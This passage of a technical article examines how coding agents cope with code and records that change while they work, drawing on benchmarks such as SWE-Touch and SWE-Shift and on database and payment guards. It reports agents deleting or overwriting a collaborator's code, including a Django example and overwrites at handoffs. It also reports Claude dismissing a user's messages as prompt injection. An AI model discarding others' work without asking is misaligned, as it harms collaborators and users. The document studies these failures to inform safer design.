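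### Separate working copies

Agents can avoid most of these refusals by working on a copy that nobody else edits. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, supports this with worktrees. A worktree is an additional folder with its own copy of the project's files, usually on its own branch, and it shares the project's history with the original folder. Claude Code can create a worktree and move its session there, and it can start subagents in their own worktrees.

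The colleague's change to limits.py now stays out of the agent's folder, so the file there still matches what the agent read. But the agent's copy is behind the main branch, and the check-use gap now runs from the creation of the worktree until someone merges the agent's branch, which may be hours or days later.

Moving an agent to a worktree can also make its earlier readings stale. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection of prompts extracted from the program, includes one for telling a subagent that it has inherited another session's context but is working in its own worktree. The subagent needs to know this because the inherited context may describe changes that exist only in the other session's folder, such as uncommitted edits.

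When someone merges the branch, Git compares both versions with their last common ancestor. If the agent and the colleague changed the same lines differently, Git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it. The Piebald collection also includes a prompt for returning to a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) and fixing any conflicts, failures or comments. Resolving conflicts at the merge is a reasonable way to handle overlapping edits, since neither version has overwritten the other.

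In the upload example, though, Git finds no conflict, because the colleague changed only limits.py and the agent changed only upload.py. Git combines the two changes, and the program still tries to send ten files. Testing each branch separately may also miss the error, because the agent's branch still has a limit of 10 and the colleague's branch doesn't have the new code. A test that uploads more than five files would catch it, but only if someone runs it on the merged version.

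## Do coding agents notice when the repository changes under them?

The edit checks in coding tools can make an agent reread a changed file, but the agent still has to work out what the change means for its task. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study, tested this on agents that start out of date. It took 21 popular Python projects and, in each test case, rolled one function back to an older version that no longer fitted the rest of the code, so that a test failed. The agent had 30 turns to find and repair the mismatch. The study ran seven models on 300 cases chosen from 24,332. Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 28.18% of the cases, and the two Llama 3.1 models repaired at most 2.67%. Agents could also ask a simulated colleague who knew the answer, but they spent less than 5% of their turns doing so.

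Those models are old now, and in SyncMind nothing changes once the agent has started. Two benchmarks from 2026, SWE-Touch and SWE-Shift, change the project while the agent is working.

### A user edit that conflicts with the repair

SWE-Touch builds on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a repair works. Tan and colleagues prepared 200 of these tasks in three steps:

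1. Three models attempt each task, and a program picks out the code that all of them changed or, failing that, read.
2. A separate agent writes a small edit near this code. The edit looks plausible but rests on a mistaken idea of what the repair needs. It changes seven lines on average.
3. Tests confirm that the edit does not fix the bug by itself. In most cases, they also confirm that the known correct repair fails when it is combined with the edit.

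During the evaluation, the harness inserts the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code. It does this up to three times, restoring the edit if the agent has removed it. Each time, another model playing the user sends a message saying that the change is already in place and that the agent should build on it.

Nine models each attempted every task three times with the edits and three times without. In the table, a lost task is one the model solved in most runs without the edits but not with them, and a gained task is the reverse.

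| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits | Change in points | Tasks lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 7 / 3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 8 / 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 34 / 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 33 / 10 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 15 / 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 28 / 7 |
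| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 25 / 16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 18 / 9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 47 / 9 |

Success rates fell by an average of 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8's rate barely fell, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's dropped by more than a quarter. GPT 5.5 gained almost as many tasks as it lost, so its small drop may be chance. Together, the nine models lost 215 tasks and gained 71, which suggests that about a third of the losses were ordinary variation between runs.

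The interruption alone doesn't seem to cause the drop in success. Tan and colleagues also tried a helpful edit, a small step toward the correct repair, on seven of the models. Their average success changed by only 0.1 points, whereas the conflicting edits lowered the same models' average by 7.2 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the harness inserted the helpful edit once and the conflicting one up to three times.

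The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, did less well on one of two benchmarks with longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, where a typical repair changes hundreds of lines, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. Neither lost any points on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. These results are rough, because 10 points is only two or three tasks.

### Missing the edit or going along with it

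SWE-Touch announces each edit in a message, so it mostly tests whether an agent can reconcile a change with its task, not whether it detects the change. Its closest test of detection is a variant in which the harness inserted the edits silently. Tan and colleagues ran this variant once on each of four models, and success rates fell by 1.0 to 9.5 points. With the messages added, they fell by 1.5 to 12.0 points, so the messages made no clear difference. They should have helped if the agents had failed mainly because they didn't notice the edits, but each message also urged the agent to keep the edit, which may have cancelled the benefit of the warning. The measurements are also noisy, since messages without any edit changed success rates by −2.0 to +3.0 points.

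Tan and colleagues then examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the edits but could solve the same task without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Some agents may have kept the code on purpose, so this figure does not measure how many overlooked the edit. The simulated user becomes more insistent with each message, and by the third message tells the agent to stop reverting or rewriting the code. An agent that obeys fails the tests, but a real user who gave that order might prefer that agent to one that deleted the code without asking.

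The models also failed in different ways. In more than 70% of their failures, both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro left the conflicting code in place, compared with 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude most often failed by replacing the user's code with other incorrect code, which happened in 37.9% of its failures. Models that more often removed or rewrote the edit tended to lose fewer points overall.

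One of Claude's failures shows that an agent can notice a message and still miss the change it describes. Claude was asked to fix a crash in Django, a web framework, that occurred when a program requested a blank form under certain settings. The simulated user added code that wrongly put a "delete" field on the blank form. Claude took the messages about this change for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate an agent, and ignored them. It checked the faulty line, correctly saw that nobody had fixed it, and fixed it. But it never removed the user's code, and the finished file contained three copies of it. When Claude tested its work, it saw the "delete" field and assumed it was intended.

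### One saved run, continued twice

SWE-Touch compares separate runs, which may have diverged before the edit arrives. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting a single run in two. The agent works on a repair for a set number of actions. The harness then saves the files, the conversation and the state of the tools, and continues from this point twice. The harness changes nothing in the *Clean* continuation, while in the *Shifted* continuation it makes one change that matters to the task but leaves it solvable.

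The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. The harness splits each scenario at nine points, from early to late, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. Huang and colleagues also published two detailed examples of each kind of change, all by GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns of the table count how many of those two examples it passed.

| Kind of change | What happens | Passed, Clean | Passed, Shifted |
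|---|---|---|---|
| User implementation | A user adds valid code where the agent is working | 2 | 2 |
| User contract | A public interface or data format changes | 0 | 0 |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it uses directly | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect collaborator | A more distant dependency changes | 2 | 1 |
| Runtime and resources | A process, port, lock or cache changes | 1 | 0 |
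| Tool and session | A tool's interface or session changes, so earlier calls stop working | 0 | 0 |
| External effects | An operation's real outcome differs from what its response suggests | 1 | 0 |
| Disclosure | A constraint that already applied becomes visible | 1 | 0 |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief or repair | 2 | 0 |
| Goal revision | Someone with authority changes the goal | 0 | 0 |
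| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state | 0 | 0 |
| Misbound evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session | 1 | 0 |

The main score is the paired success rate. Write C and S for success in the Clean and Shifted continuations, and P for a task that the agent had already completed before the change was due, each being 1 or 0. A pair scores

max(C × S, P)

so the agent normally has to succeed both with and without the change. The overall rate averages these scores over the nine points and gives each kind of change equal weight.

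All 17 systems did worse after a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35% of Clean continuations and 24.79% of Shifted ones. Its paired success rate was 20.34%.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A continuation has to pass every check that applies to it, and more checks apply to Shifted continuations. For example, the agent must observe the current state after the change and before its first edit, so a correct repair can fail because the agent skipped that observation.

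Chance lowers the paired rate too, since the same model can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting point. If GPT-6 Astra had a 67.35% chance of success in every scenario, two continuations with no change in either would both succeed 45% of the time. If its results were perfectly repeatable, both would succeed 67.35% of the time. The benchmark has no second Clean continuation, so we don't know where in this range the true value lies. But even 45% is more than twice the measured 20.34%, so chance cannot explain most of the loss.

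In the published examples, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the check for a fresh observation in at least 18 of the 24 Shifted runs but met all the requirements in only four. Failing to look again therefore can't explain most of the failures, though a fresh look doesn't prove that the model recognized what had changed.

Huang and colleagues also gave five of the weaker systems a notice that something had changed, then a summary of the current state, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points, to at most 17.5%. In four of the five systems, deleting the old conversation produced the largest gain. This fits Lyu and colleagues' point that a model keeps relying on old values while they remain in its context. Raising the limit on model input and output from 4 million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points.

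### Tests that pass after a colleague's work is gone

A project's own tests may not reveal that an agent has mishandled a change. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20 Shifted examples, and in 9 of them the check on the task itself passed but something else failed.

One of these also involved Django, which records changes to a database's structure as a series of steps called migrations. The task was to make Django drop a pair of steps that add an index and then remove it. After the agent found the relevant code, a collaborator added a method that decides when Django may combine such steps, and a setting that switches it on or off. The agent first called the new method in its repair, but later deleted both the method and the setting and compared the index names directly. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the collaborator's change, but the benchmark's separate check found that the method was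 missing.

The agent had seen the collaborator's code, since it used that code before deleting it. A read-before-edit rule would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had read the current version. It seems to have treated the method as part of its own unfinished repair instead of as work that someone else might need.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour when two agents took turns on the same code. An agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 15% of handoffs, and in 30% when it could see the history of earlier edits. The transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own task, treated them as incorrect attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

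### What the zeros measure

In SWE-Shift, none of the 17 systems achieved paired success on stale evidence or on tool and session changes, across 1,530 pairs of continuations for each. Given the details of the scenarios, this doesn't show that every current agent acts on stale evidence whenever it gets the chance.

In both published stale-evidence examples, the repository doesn't change. The agent can fetch evidence about the task through a channel, which the harness switches to an outdated result. To pass, the agent has to switch the channel back, fetch the evidence again, complete the repair and keep its edits within the permitted files. An agent that ignored the channel, read the current code and repaired it correctly would still fail.

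GPT-5.6 Sol failed the two examples for different reasons. One concerned gRPC, a library that lets programs call each other over a network. The agent edited the code and ran the available tests but never switched the channel back, and its repair also failed the task check. The other concerned scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The agent had to add a missing package to a report of installed versions. It switched the channel back and made a correct repair, but it didn't fetch the evidence again, and it edited files it wasn't permitted to change.

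In both examples, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the Clean continuation, in which the evidence never became stale. A pair can score only if the Clean continuation succeeds or the agent finishes early, so these two pairs would have scored zero however well the agent handled the change. The same is true of both examples of tool and session changes.

Huang and colleagues don't report Clean success separately for each kind of change, so we can't tell how many of the other zeros arose this way. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system, could have failed every Clean continuation in both of these kinds and still reached 67.35% overall, if it had succeeded in about 81% of the rest.

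The scenarios are solvable. Huang and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each one, using only the tools available to the agent, and every solution passes at all nine points. But they wrote these solutions to meet the checks, whereas an agent has to discover what each scenario requires. The zeros show that the scenarios are very hard to pass in full, but not how often an agent relies on an outdated result when it could otherwise have done the task.

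Scores for some other kinds of change are easier to interpret because they are well above zero. Kimi-K3's paired success rate was 63.5% when a user added code where the agent was working, and GPT-6 Astra's was 57.3% when a distant dependency changed. At least some agents can evidently keep working despite ordinary code changes.

### Do stronger models lose less?

On SWE-Touch's main tasks, the two strongest models lost the least and the weakest lost the most. For SWE-Shift, the share of Clean successes that each system repeated after the change is a fairer measure than the drop in percentage points. The point drops seem to show the opposite pattern from SWE-Touch, since GPT-6 Astra fell by 43 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next, the weakest system, by less than 7. However, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in only 10.71% of Clean continuations, so it could not have fallen by more than 10.71 points.

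| System | Clean | Shifted | Share of Clean successes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 23.94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 29.15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 34.63% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.47% | 5.91% | 27.84% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71% | 4.12% | 14.97% |

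By this measure, a system's strength makes little difference. Fifteen of the 17 systems repeated between 21% and 35% of their Clean successes, and only the two weakest repeated a smaller share. Stronger systems completed more tasks after a change, but mainly because they could do more of the tasks without the change.

The benchmarks probably give conflicting results because they reward opposite responses. In SWE-Touch the agent has to override a user's incorrect edit, while in many SWE-Shift scenarios it has to keep new code that is correct. An agent that always restored its own version would do well on SWE-Touch but fail those SWE-Shift scenarios. An agent that programs well can pass SWE-Touch by writing the correct repair again, but that skill isn't enough to decide which of a colleague's changes to preserve.

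Three models appear in both benchmarks and rank in the same order. Kimi K2.6 kept the largest share of its successes in each, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro and then MiniMax M2.7. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common.

Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three points in the run than at one of the first three. Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 percentage points lower, while a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. Late changes may be harder because the agent has more finished work to revise and more outdated text in its context, but SWE-Shift doesn't separate these explanations.

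The four strongest systems in SWE-Shift are newer than any of the commercial models in SWE-Touch, so the comparison cannot show whether newer models handle a user's conflicting edit better. Newer models do not reliably detect unannounced changes. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on office software in which a value changed silently after the model had seen it. The model failed all 16 clinic bookings in which an appointment's location changed. But when the payment limit on an insurance claim changed, it looked up the policy again without a reminder and approved the right amount in all ten cases.

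## Should a write be blocked because something changed, or only because the action is no longer right?

Many of the systems agents act on, such as databases and online shops, can test a condition and apply a change in a single step. An agent that issues a refund or buys a ticket through such a system can avoid a gap between its last check and the action. But the agent has to send the condition, which determines which changes stop the action. A version guard blocks the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it, while a predicate guard blocks it only if the conditions stated for the write no longer hold.

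### An audit note and a failed validation

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a data snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset that an agent is about to promote to official use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. The data must also be intact. In SQL, the language of most databases, each guard is a single conditional update:

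```
-- version guard
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 'S' AND version = 17;

-- predicate guard
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 'S' AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK';
```

The database checks the WHERE conditions on the row it is about to change, so no other program can alter that row between the check and the change. If no row matches, the database reports that it updated zero rows. The harness has to check this number, because SQL doesn't treat zero rows as an error.

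Suppose an audit program adds a note to the record between the model's read and its write. The note moves the record to version 18, so the version guard blocks the write. The predicate guard allows it because the snapshot is still fit for promotion. If a validation test fails instead, the record also moves to version 18, and both guards block the write. The table also includes a stricter global guard, which blocks the write if anything in the system has changed.

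| Change before the write | Record's version | Global guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | 17 → 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A program adds an audit note to the record | 17 → 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program logs a note elsewhere | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

### Sixteen operations under each guard

To compare the guards, Zheng and colleagues ran the sixteen infrastructure operations from their simulator on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They ran each operation in eleven situations. In five, the action had become wrong by the time of the write, sometimes because another program had already done it. They paired each of these with a situation in which something changed but the action was still right. In the last situation, nothing changed.

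A second program made each change at the worst possible moment, either just before the write or between a check and the write. Running each combination 20 times gave 3,520 decisions per method. Zheng and colleagues scripted the agent's actions, so these results measure the guards and not a model.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe completions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
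| Read and check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

When the change was harmless, the version guard blocked 80% of writes, the global guard blocked all of them, and the predicate guard blocked none. The three guards were equally safe, so the predicate guard's only advantage was that it let more correct actions through.

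Even a perfect guard could not complete every trial, because in some the right choice was to do nothing. The predicate guard completed the 54.5% of cases where the action was still right. The other 19.9 points seem to be cases where another program had already achieved the intended result, which Zheng and colleagues also count as a safe completion.

The last two rows show results for the database's own protections. A serializable transaction reads the database row, checks the conditions in the application and writes, and the database makes it start over if another program interferes. It did as well as the predicate guard but took over three times as long. A row lock makes the other program wait until the agent's write has finished. Many of the invalidating changes then arrived too late to matter, which explains the higher score.

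The 80% figure doesn't describe ordinary systems, because it depends on the test's mix of changes. Four of the five harmless changes advanced the record's version, and a version guard blocks any write that follows such a change. In a second experiment, up to sixteen programs changed records at random moments, each 20 times a second, while agents waited up to 0.3 seconds before writing. At the heaviest load, the share of attempts that the version guard blocked needlessly rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A version guard is therefore a reasonable choice for a record that rarely changes, such as a contract, but a poor one for a record that other programs update constantly.

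The separate check also looked much better when changes arrived at random times. Reading and checking just before the write was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with as many as 66.0% without a check. The gap between the check and the write was usually less than a millisecond, so changes rarely arrived during it.

### Why the harness must keep the version number

A version guard needs the version number of the record the agent read. Either the harness saves this number when it fetches the record, or the model copies it into its proposed action. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods by replaying 3,456 actions that three small models had proposed. The version guard allowed no unsafe writes when the harness supplied the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied it.

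The failures happened when a model wrote a different version number from the one it had read. If the model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes through. All the unsafe writes in this replay came from Phi-4-mini, which wrote a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and caused an unsafe write in 14.7% of decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly. In a separate replay, Llama-3.2-3B had about the same failure rate as Phi-4-mini.

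The best current models would probably make this mistake much less often, but the harness already has the version number, so there is no good reason to rely on the model to repeat it. When version numbers count upward, a miscopied number can also easily match the current version. With a long random tag, as is often used on the web, a copying error would almost always cause a needless block instead of an unsafe write.

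The version number sent with a write must also come from the reading the model based its decision on. If the harness fetches the record again in the background and sends the new version number, 18, with the old decision, the guard passes even though the model never saw the failed validation. The harness may use a newer version number only if the model, or a program that tests the conditions, has examined the newer record.

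### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A predicate guard protects only against the changes its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangerous changes that the guard's conditions left out, with 20 trials of each, and the guard allowed the write every time.

| Action | What changed after the agent's reading | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Someone promoted a newer one | Blocks | Allows |
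| Grant a role | The approval expired | Blocks | Allows |
| Replace a leaked password or key | Someone else began replacing it | Blocks | Allows |
| Delete an unused file | A job began to use it | Allows | Allows |
| Give a job more workers | Other jobs used up the quota | Allows | Allows |

The researchers chose these five changes because the predicate guard's conditions did not cover them, so the 100% failure rate doesn't measure how often developers forget a condition. The version guard caught three of the five because it blocks a write after any change to the record the agent is acting on, whereas a predicate guard allows the write unless its developers anticipated the change. The other two changes were in separate tables, which neither guard checked.

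Zheng and colleagues also removed conditions one at a time and replayed the models' proposals. The share of unsafe decisions was 8.0% without the condition that policy allows the action, 6.4% without the condition on the resource's status (such as "the job has failed"), and 4.0% without the condition that nobody has already done the action. Removing the condition that the data is intact had no effect, because the condition that nobody has already done the action happened to catch the same cases. Removing both allowed some half-finished actions that either condition alone would have blocked. Some overlap between conditions is therefore useful, since one may catch cases that another misses.

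A guard can also fail because its condition is wrong. In one version, the guard tested the right facts on the wrong record of the same kind, and most models made unsafe decisions about 15% of the time. In another, the guard relied on a stale observation itself. It read the policy from a cache that the system updated only occasionally, so it missed every revoked permission.

### A condition that depends on another table

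Deleting an unused file is only safe if no job refers to it, and the references are in another table. An obvious repair is to add that requirement to the update:

```
UPDATE files SET deleted = true WHERE id = 'F' AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM file_references WHERE file_id = 'F');
```

This works if the reference is already in the table when the deletion starts. It can fail when a job adds a reference at the same time:

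1. The job locks the file's row and adds its reference, but has not yet committed the change.
2. The deletion starts. PostgreSQL fixes its view of the data at this moment, and the view doesn't include the new reference.
3. The deletion waits for the lock on the file's row.
4. The job commits and releases the lock.
5. The deletion continues with its old view, finds no reference and deletes the file.

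The better repair splits the deletion into two statements inside one transaction. The first locks the file's row, and the second checks for references. The second statement starts after the wait for the lock, so its view includes the job's reference. Zheng and colleagues ran each version 100 times in each situation.

| Deletion | Wrong deletions when the reference already exists | Wrong deletions when it arrives at the same time | Median time |
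|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the file's row only | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 2.10 ms |
| With the reference check added | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
| With the lock first, then the check | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 2.31 ms |

The lock adds only a fifth of a millisecond, but it prevents the problem only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. That is harder to ensure, because an agent's developers may not control those programs.

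### Using a version change as a reason to check

A harness can combine the two guards by treating a changed version as a reason to test the conditions again. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, built a system called ATR on this idea. (They are a different group from the one behind CoAgent.) In their main example, an agent proposes to refund £80 for a defective item, under a limit of £100, and then waits for approval. Each of these changes advances a version number:

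| Change during the wait | Is the refund still right? | ATR's response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer changes their display name | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | No | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block |

For each pending action, ATR stores what the agent read and the conditions that justified the action, written so that ordinary code can test them. When something changes, ATR tests only the affected conditions. Just before the action, it compares versions again, tests the affected conditions on current data, and sends the write with the version it just checked. If the record changes between the test and the write, the write fails and ATR tests the conditions again.

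With this method, a harness could get most of the benefit of a predicate guard from a service that supports only version checks, such as one that accepts HTTP's If-Match header. It would fetch the current record, test the conditions in code and write with the new tag. These steps don't call the model again, so a harmless change would delay the write by milliseconds instead of a new round of reasoning.

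ATR also partly addresses forgotten conditions. If developers are unsure which inputs a decision relied on, ATR can link the action to everything the model received. A change to any input without its own rule then stops the action. This should catch the first three of the five changes in the table above, since they all altered the record the agent had read. An explicit rule could still let audit notes through. ATR cannot help with a reference or quota that the agent never read.

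ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs. A simpler system that started over after every version change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the action was still right. However, the runs repeat only 15 cases, and the same developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the perfect score mainly shows that ATR follows its rules. When Lyu, Ren and colleagues deliberately left out the one link that mattered in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR allowed 9.97% of the unsafe actions.

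Neither their experiments nor those of Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model can work out the right conditions from a user's request. Developers can write the conditions once for a fixed operation such as a refund, but someone or something has to turn a request such as "book me something sensible for Tuesday" into conditions before a guard can test them.

### Prices and stock at checkout

If the order includes the $600 limit from the ticket example, the seller or the payment company can check it before the payment goes through. Similarly, an order for "two seats together or none" is safe even if the agent's earlier reading of "two seats left" is out of date, as long as the seller checks for the seats in the same step that takes them out of stock.

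Several published protocols now let agents buy through direct requests to a seller instead of clicks on a page. One is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The seller calculates every amount and manages the stock, as ACP's *Getting started for Sellers* explains. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, each request to create, change or complete a checkout returns the seller's current items, prices and totals, so the agent gets a fresh reading at every step.

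The request that completes an ACP purchase contains the payment data and, optionally, details about the buyer. It has no field for the total the buyer expects or the most they will pay. If the seller can't fill the order, it returns an error. But a price rise doesn't prevent a seller from filling an order, so only the seller's own rules or a limit on the payment can protect the buyer from one.

The basic checkout in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is similar. UCP's *Checkout Capability* makes the seller's response authoritative, and the completion request has no field for an expected price. The seller can answer that the checkout is "incomplete" because something has changed. Unless the seller supports the signed conditions described below, the user has to finish the purchase in a trusted interface, where they can see the current total. A checkout session stays open for six hours by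 default, but this doesn't mean the seller will hold the price or the seats that long.

UCP does let a buyer attach a condition about units. In its example, a supplier sells fasteners by the kilogram, but an agent with stale data orders 2.75 pounds. The agent can state the unit it assumes, and the seller must then check it against the unit actually used for the sale. The seller may convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and flag the change, or reject it, but may not silently treat 2.75 as kilograms. The same kind of condition would work for prices.

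AP2, a protocol for authorizing agents' payments, does provide conditions on price. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves one exact checkout. A user who will be away can instead sign a set of conditions in advance. With UCP and AP2 together, the ticket purchase would go like this:

1. The user signs a limit of $600, with an expiry time.
2. The agent requests a checkout, and the seller returns signed terms with a total of $500.
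3. The agent signs an authorization for exactly those terms.
4. The company that supplies the payment credential checks that $500 is within the user's limit before releasing it.
5. The seller checks that the signed terms still match the current checkout, then completes the sale.

Step 4 is a predicate guard and step 5 works like a version guard. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the seller to compare the checkout's identifier, totals and items with the current ones. If the seller has raised the total to $550 since signing, the match fails. The agent can then request new terms and sign again without asking the user, because $550 is still under the limit. If the new total is $700, step 4 stops the purchase. A user who approved the exact $500 checkout would have to approve again in either case.

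These checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the seller or the payment company also uses a language model. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. An agent also has to wait for a rejection before it presents the user's conditions with another purchase, so that it doesn't buy the ticket twice.

A signed condition can still be misread. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so a $600 limit is written as 60000, but one of its own examples shows a maximum of 100.50, which doesn't fit that definition. If one company wrote the limit in dollars and another read it as cents, it would be wrong by a factor of 100.

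A price limit, like any predicate guard, also misses changes it doesn't test for. Suppose the new $550 ticket is non-refundable and the old one was refundable. The payment check passes because the price is within the limit, even though the user might never have wanted a non-refundable ticket. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of condition, but each needs an exact format and a rule for testing it, and the user or the agent has to think of including it.

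### Permissions and approvals that go stale

A permission is also a fact that an agent reads and then relies on. In one of the methods Zheng and colleagues tested, the program checked with a separate authorization service that the action was allowed, then wrote to the database without checking again. When someone revoked the permission between the check and the write, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all decisions unsafe. That is one situation in eleven, so the method apparently failed every time this happened. With random timing, at most 0.5% of attempts were unsafe.

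A version guard on the target record doesn't solve this, because revoking a permission doesn't change the record. Lyu, Ren and colleagues repeated one such case 100 times, changing the refund policy after ATR had checked it but before the refund. All 100 refunds went through when the write checked only the order's version, and all 100 failed when it checked the policy's version in the same step. Checking the policy this way requires the order and the policy to be in the same database, or at least some way for the database to verify the permission as it writes.

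Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call the problem stale authorization and describe MasuGate, a system for preventing it. Two requests can each be within a limit and together exceed it, as with the two agents that shared a $900 travel budget. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the program looked up the spending, passed the figure to a policy checker called Cedar and then made the transfer, about 81 went through. MasuGate allowed exactly 50 because it locked the team's budget from the policy check until the transfer was complete.

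AP2's optional spending budget for repeated purchases could have the same flaw. The company checking a payment has to add it to the total so far and compare the result with the maximum. Unless it checks and updates the total in one step, two simultaneous purchases could each pass even if together they exceed the maximum.

One of Peng and Wu's comparisons shows how much it matters to check a limit and update it in a single step. In a scripted purchasing test, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked and charged each user's daily allowance in one step, and no user exceeded it in any of five runs. It checked team budgets and stock before a separate database write, and in every run one team overspent and one item was oversold. Peng and Wu configured the toolkit this way themselves, so the result reflects their setup more than the product.

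Human approval makes the gap between reading and acting much longer. An agent may ask a manager to approve a $600 ticket when the travel budget has $900 left, but another purchase may use up the money before the manager answers. If the agent treats the approval as permanent, it overspends. A strict version guard would prevent this, but if the budget record changes once a minute on average, it is almost certain to change during a half-hour wait, so the guard would cancel nearly every approved purchase.

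Peng and Wu compared four ways to handle the wait for approval. In each test, one transfer waited while 16 unrelated transfers and one from the same budget were attempted.

| Method | What happened to the approved transfer | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | What happened to the competing transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | It went through | 0 of 16 | It had to wait |
| Check again after approval | The check rejected it | 16 of 16 | It took the money first |
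| Hold the team's budget | It went through | 16 of 16 | It waited about a second, then failed |
| Reserve the amount | It went through | 16 of 16 | It failed at once |

A hold blocks other uses of the whole budget until the manager decides, while a reservation sets aside only the amount needed. For the ticket, the system would subtract $600 from the available $900 when it asks the manager for approval. Another agent could still spend up to $300, but a request for a second $600 ticket would fail immediately. Approval turns the reservation into a payment, and refusal returns the money to the budget. Card payments often work this way, with the bank setting money aside when it authorizes a purchase and the shop collecting it later.

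Checking again is safe, but it can waste the manager's time. In a larger test with many competing transfers, it rejected every approved transfer, while holds and reservations preserved them all. But a reservation makes money unavailable while the manager decides, even if the manager then refuses the purchase, so it needs an expiry time. In the busiest version of the test, with 64 teams, reservations also slowed unrelated transfers. Only 12.4% of these finished during the wait, compared with 18.0% when the system checked again.

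Reservations suit things that people use up, such as money, seats and stock. They make little sense for permissions. If a security team revokes an employee's access while a request is waiting for approval, the revocation should take precedence, and the system should check the permission again after the approval. The same applies to a failed safety test or a new fraud warning. A single purchase may need both a reservation for the money and a fresh check of the buyer's authority.

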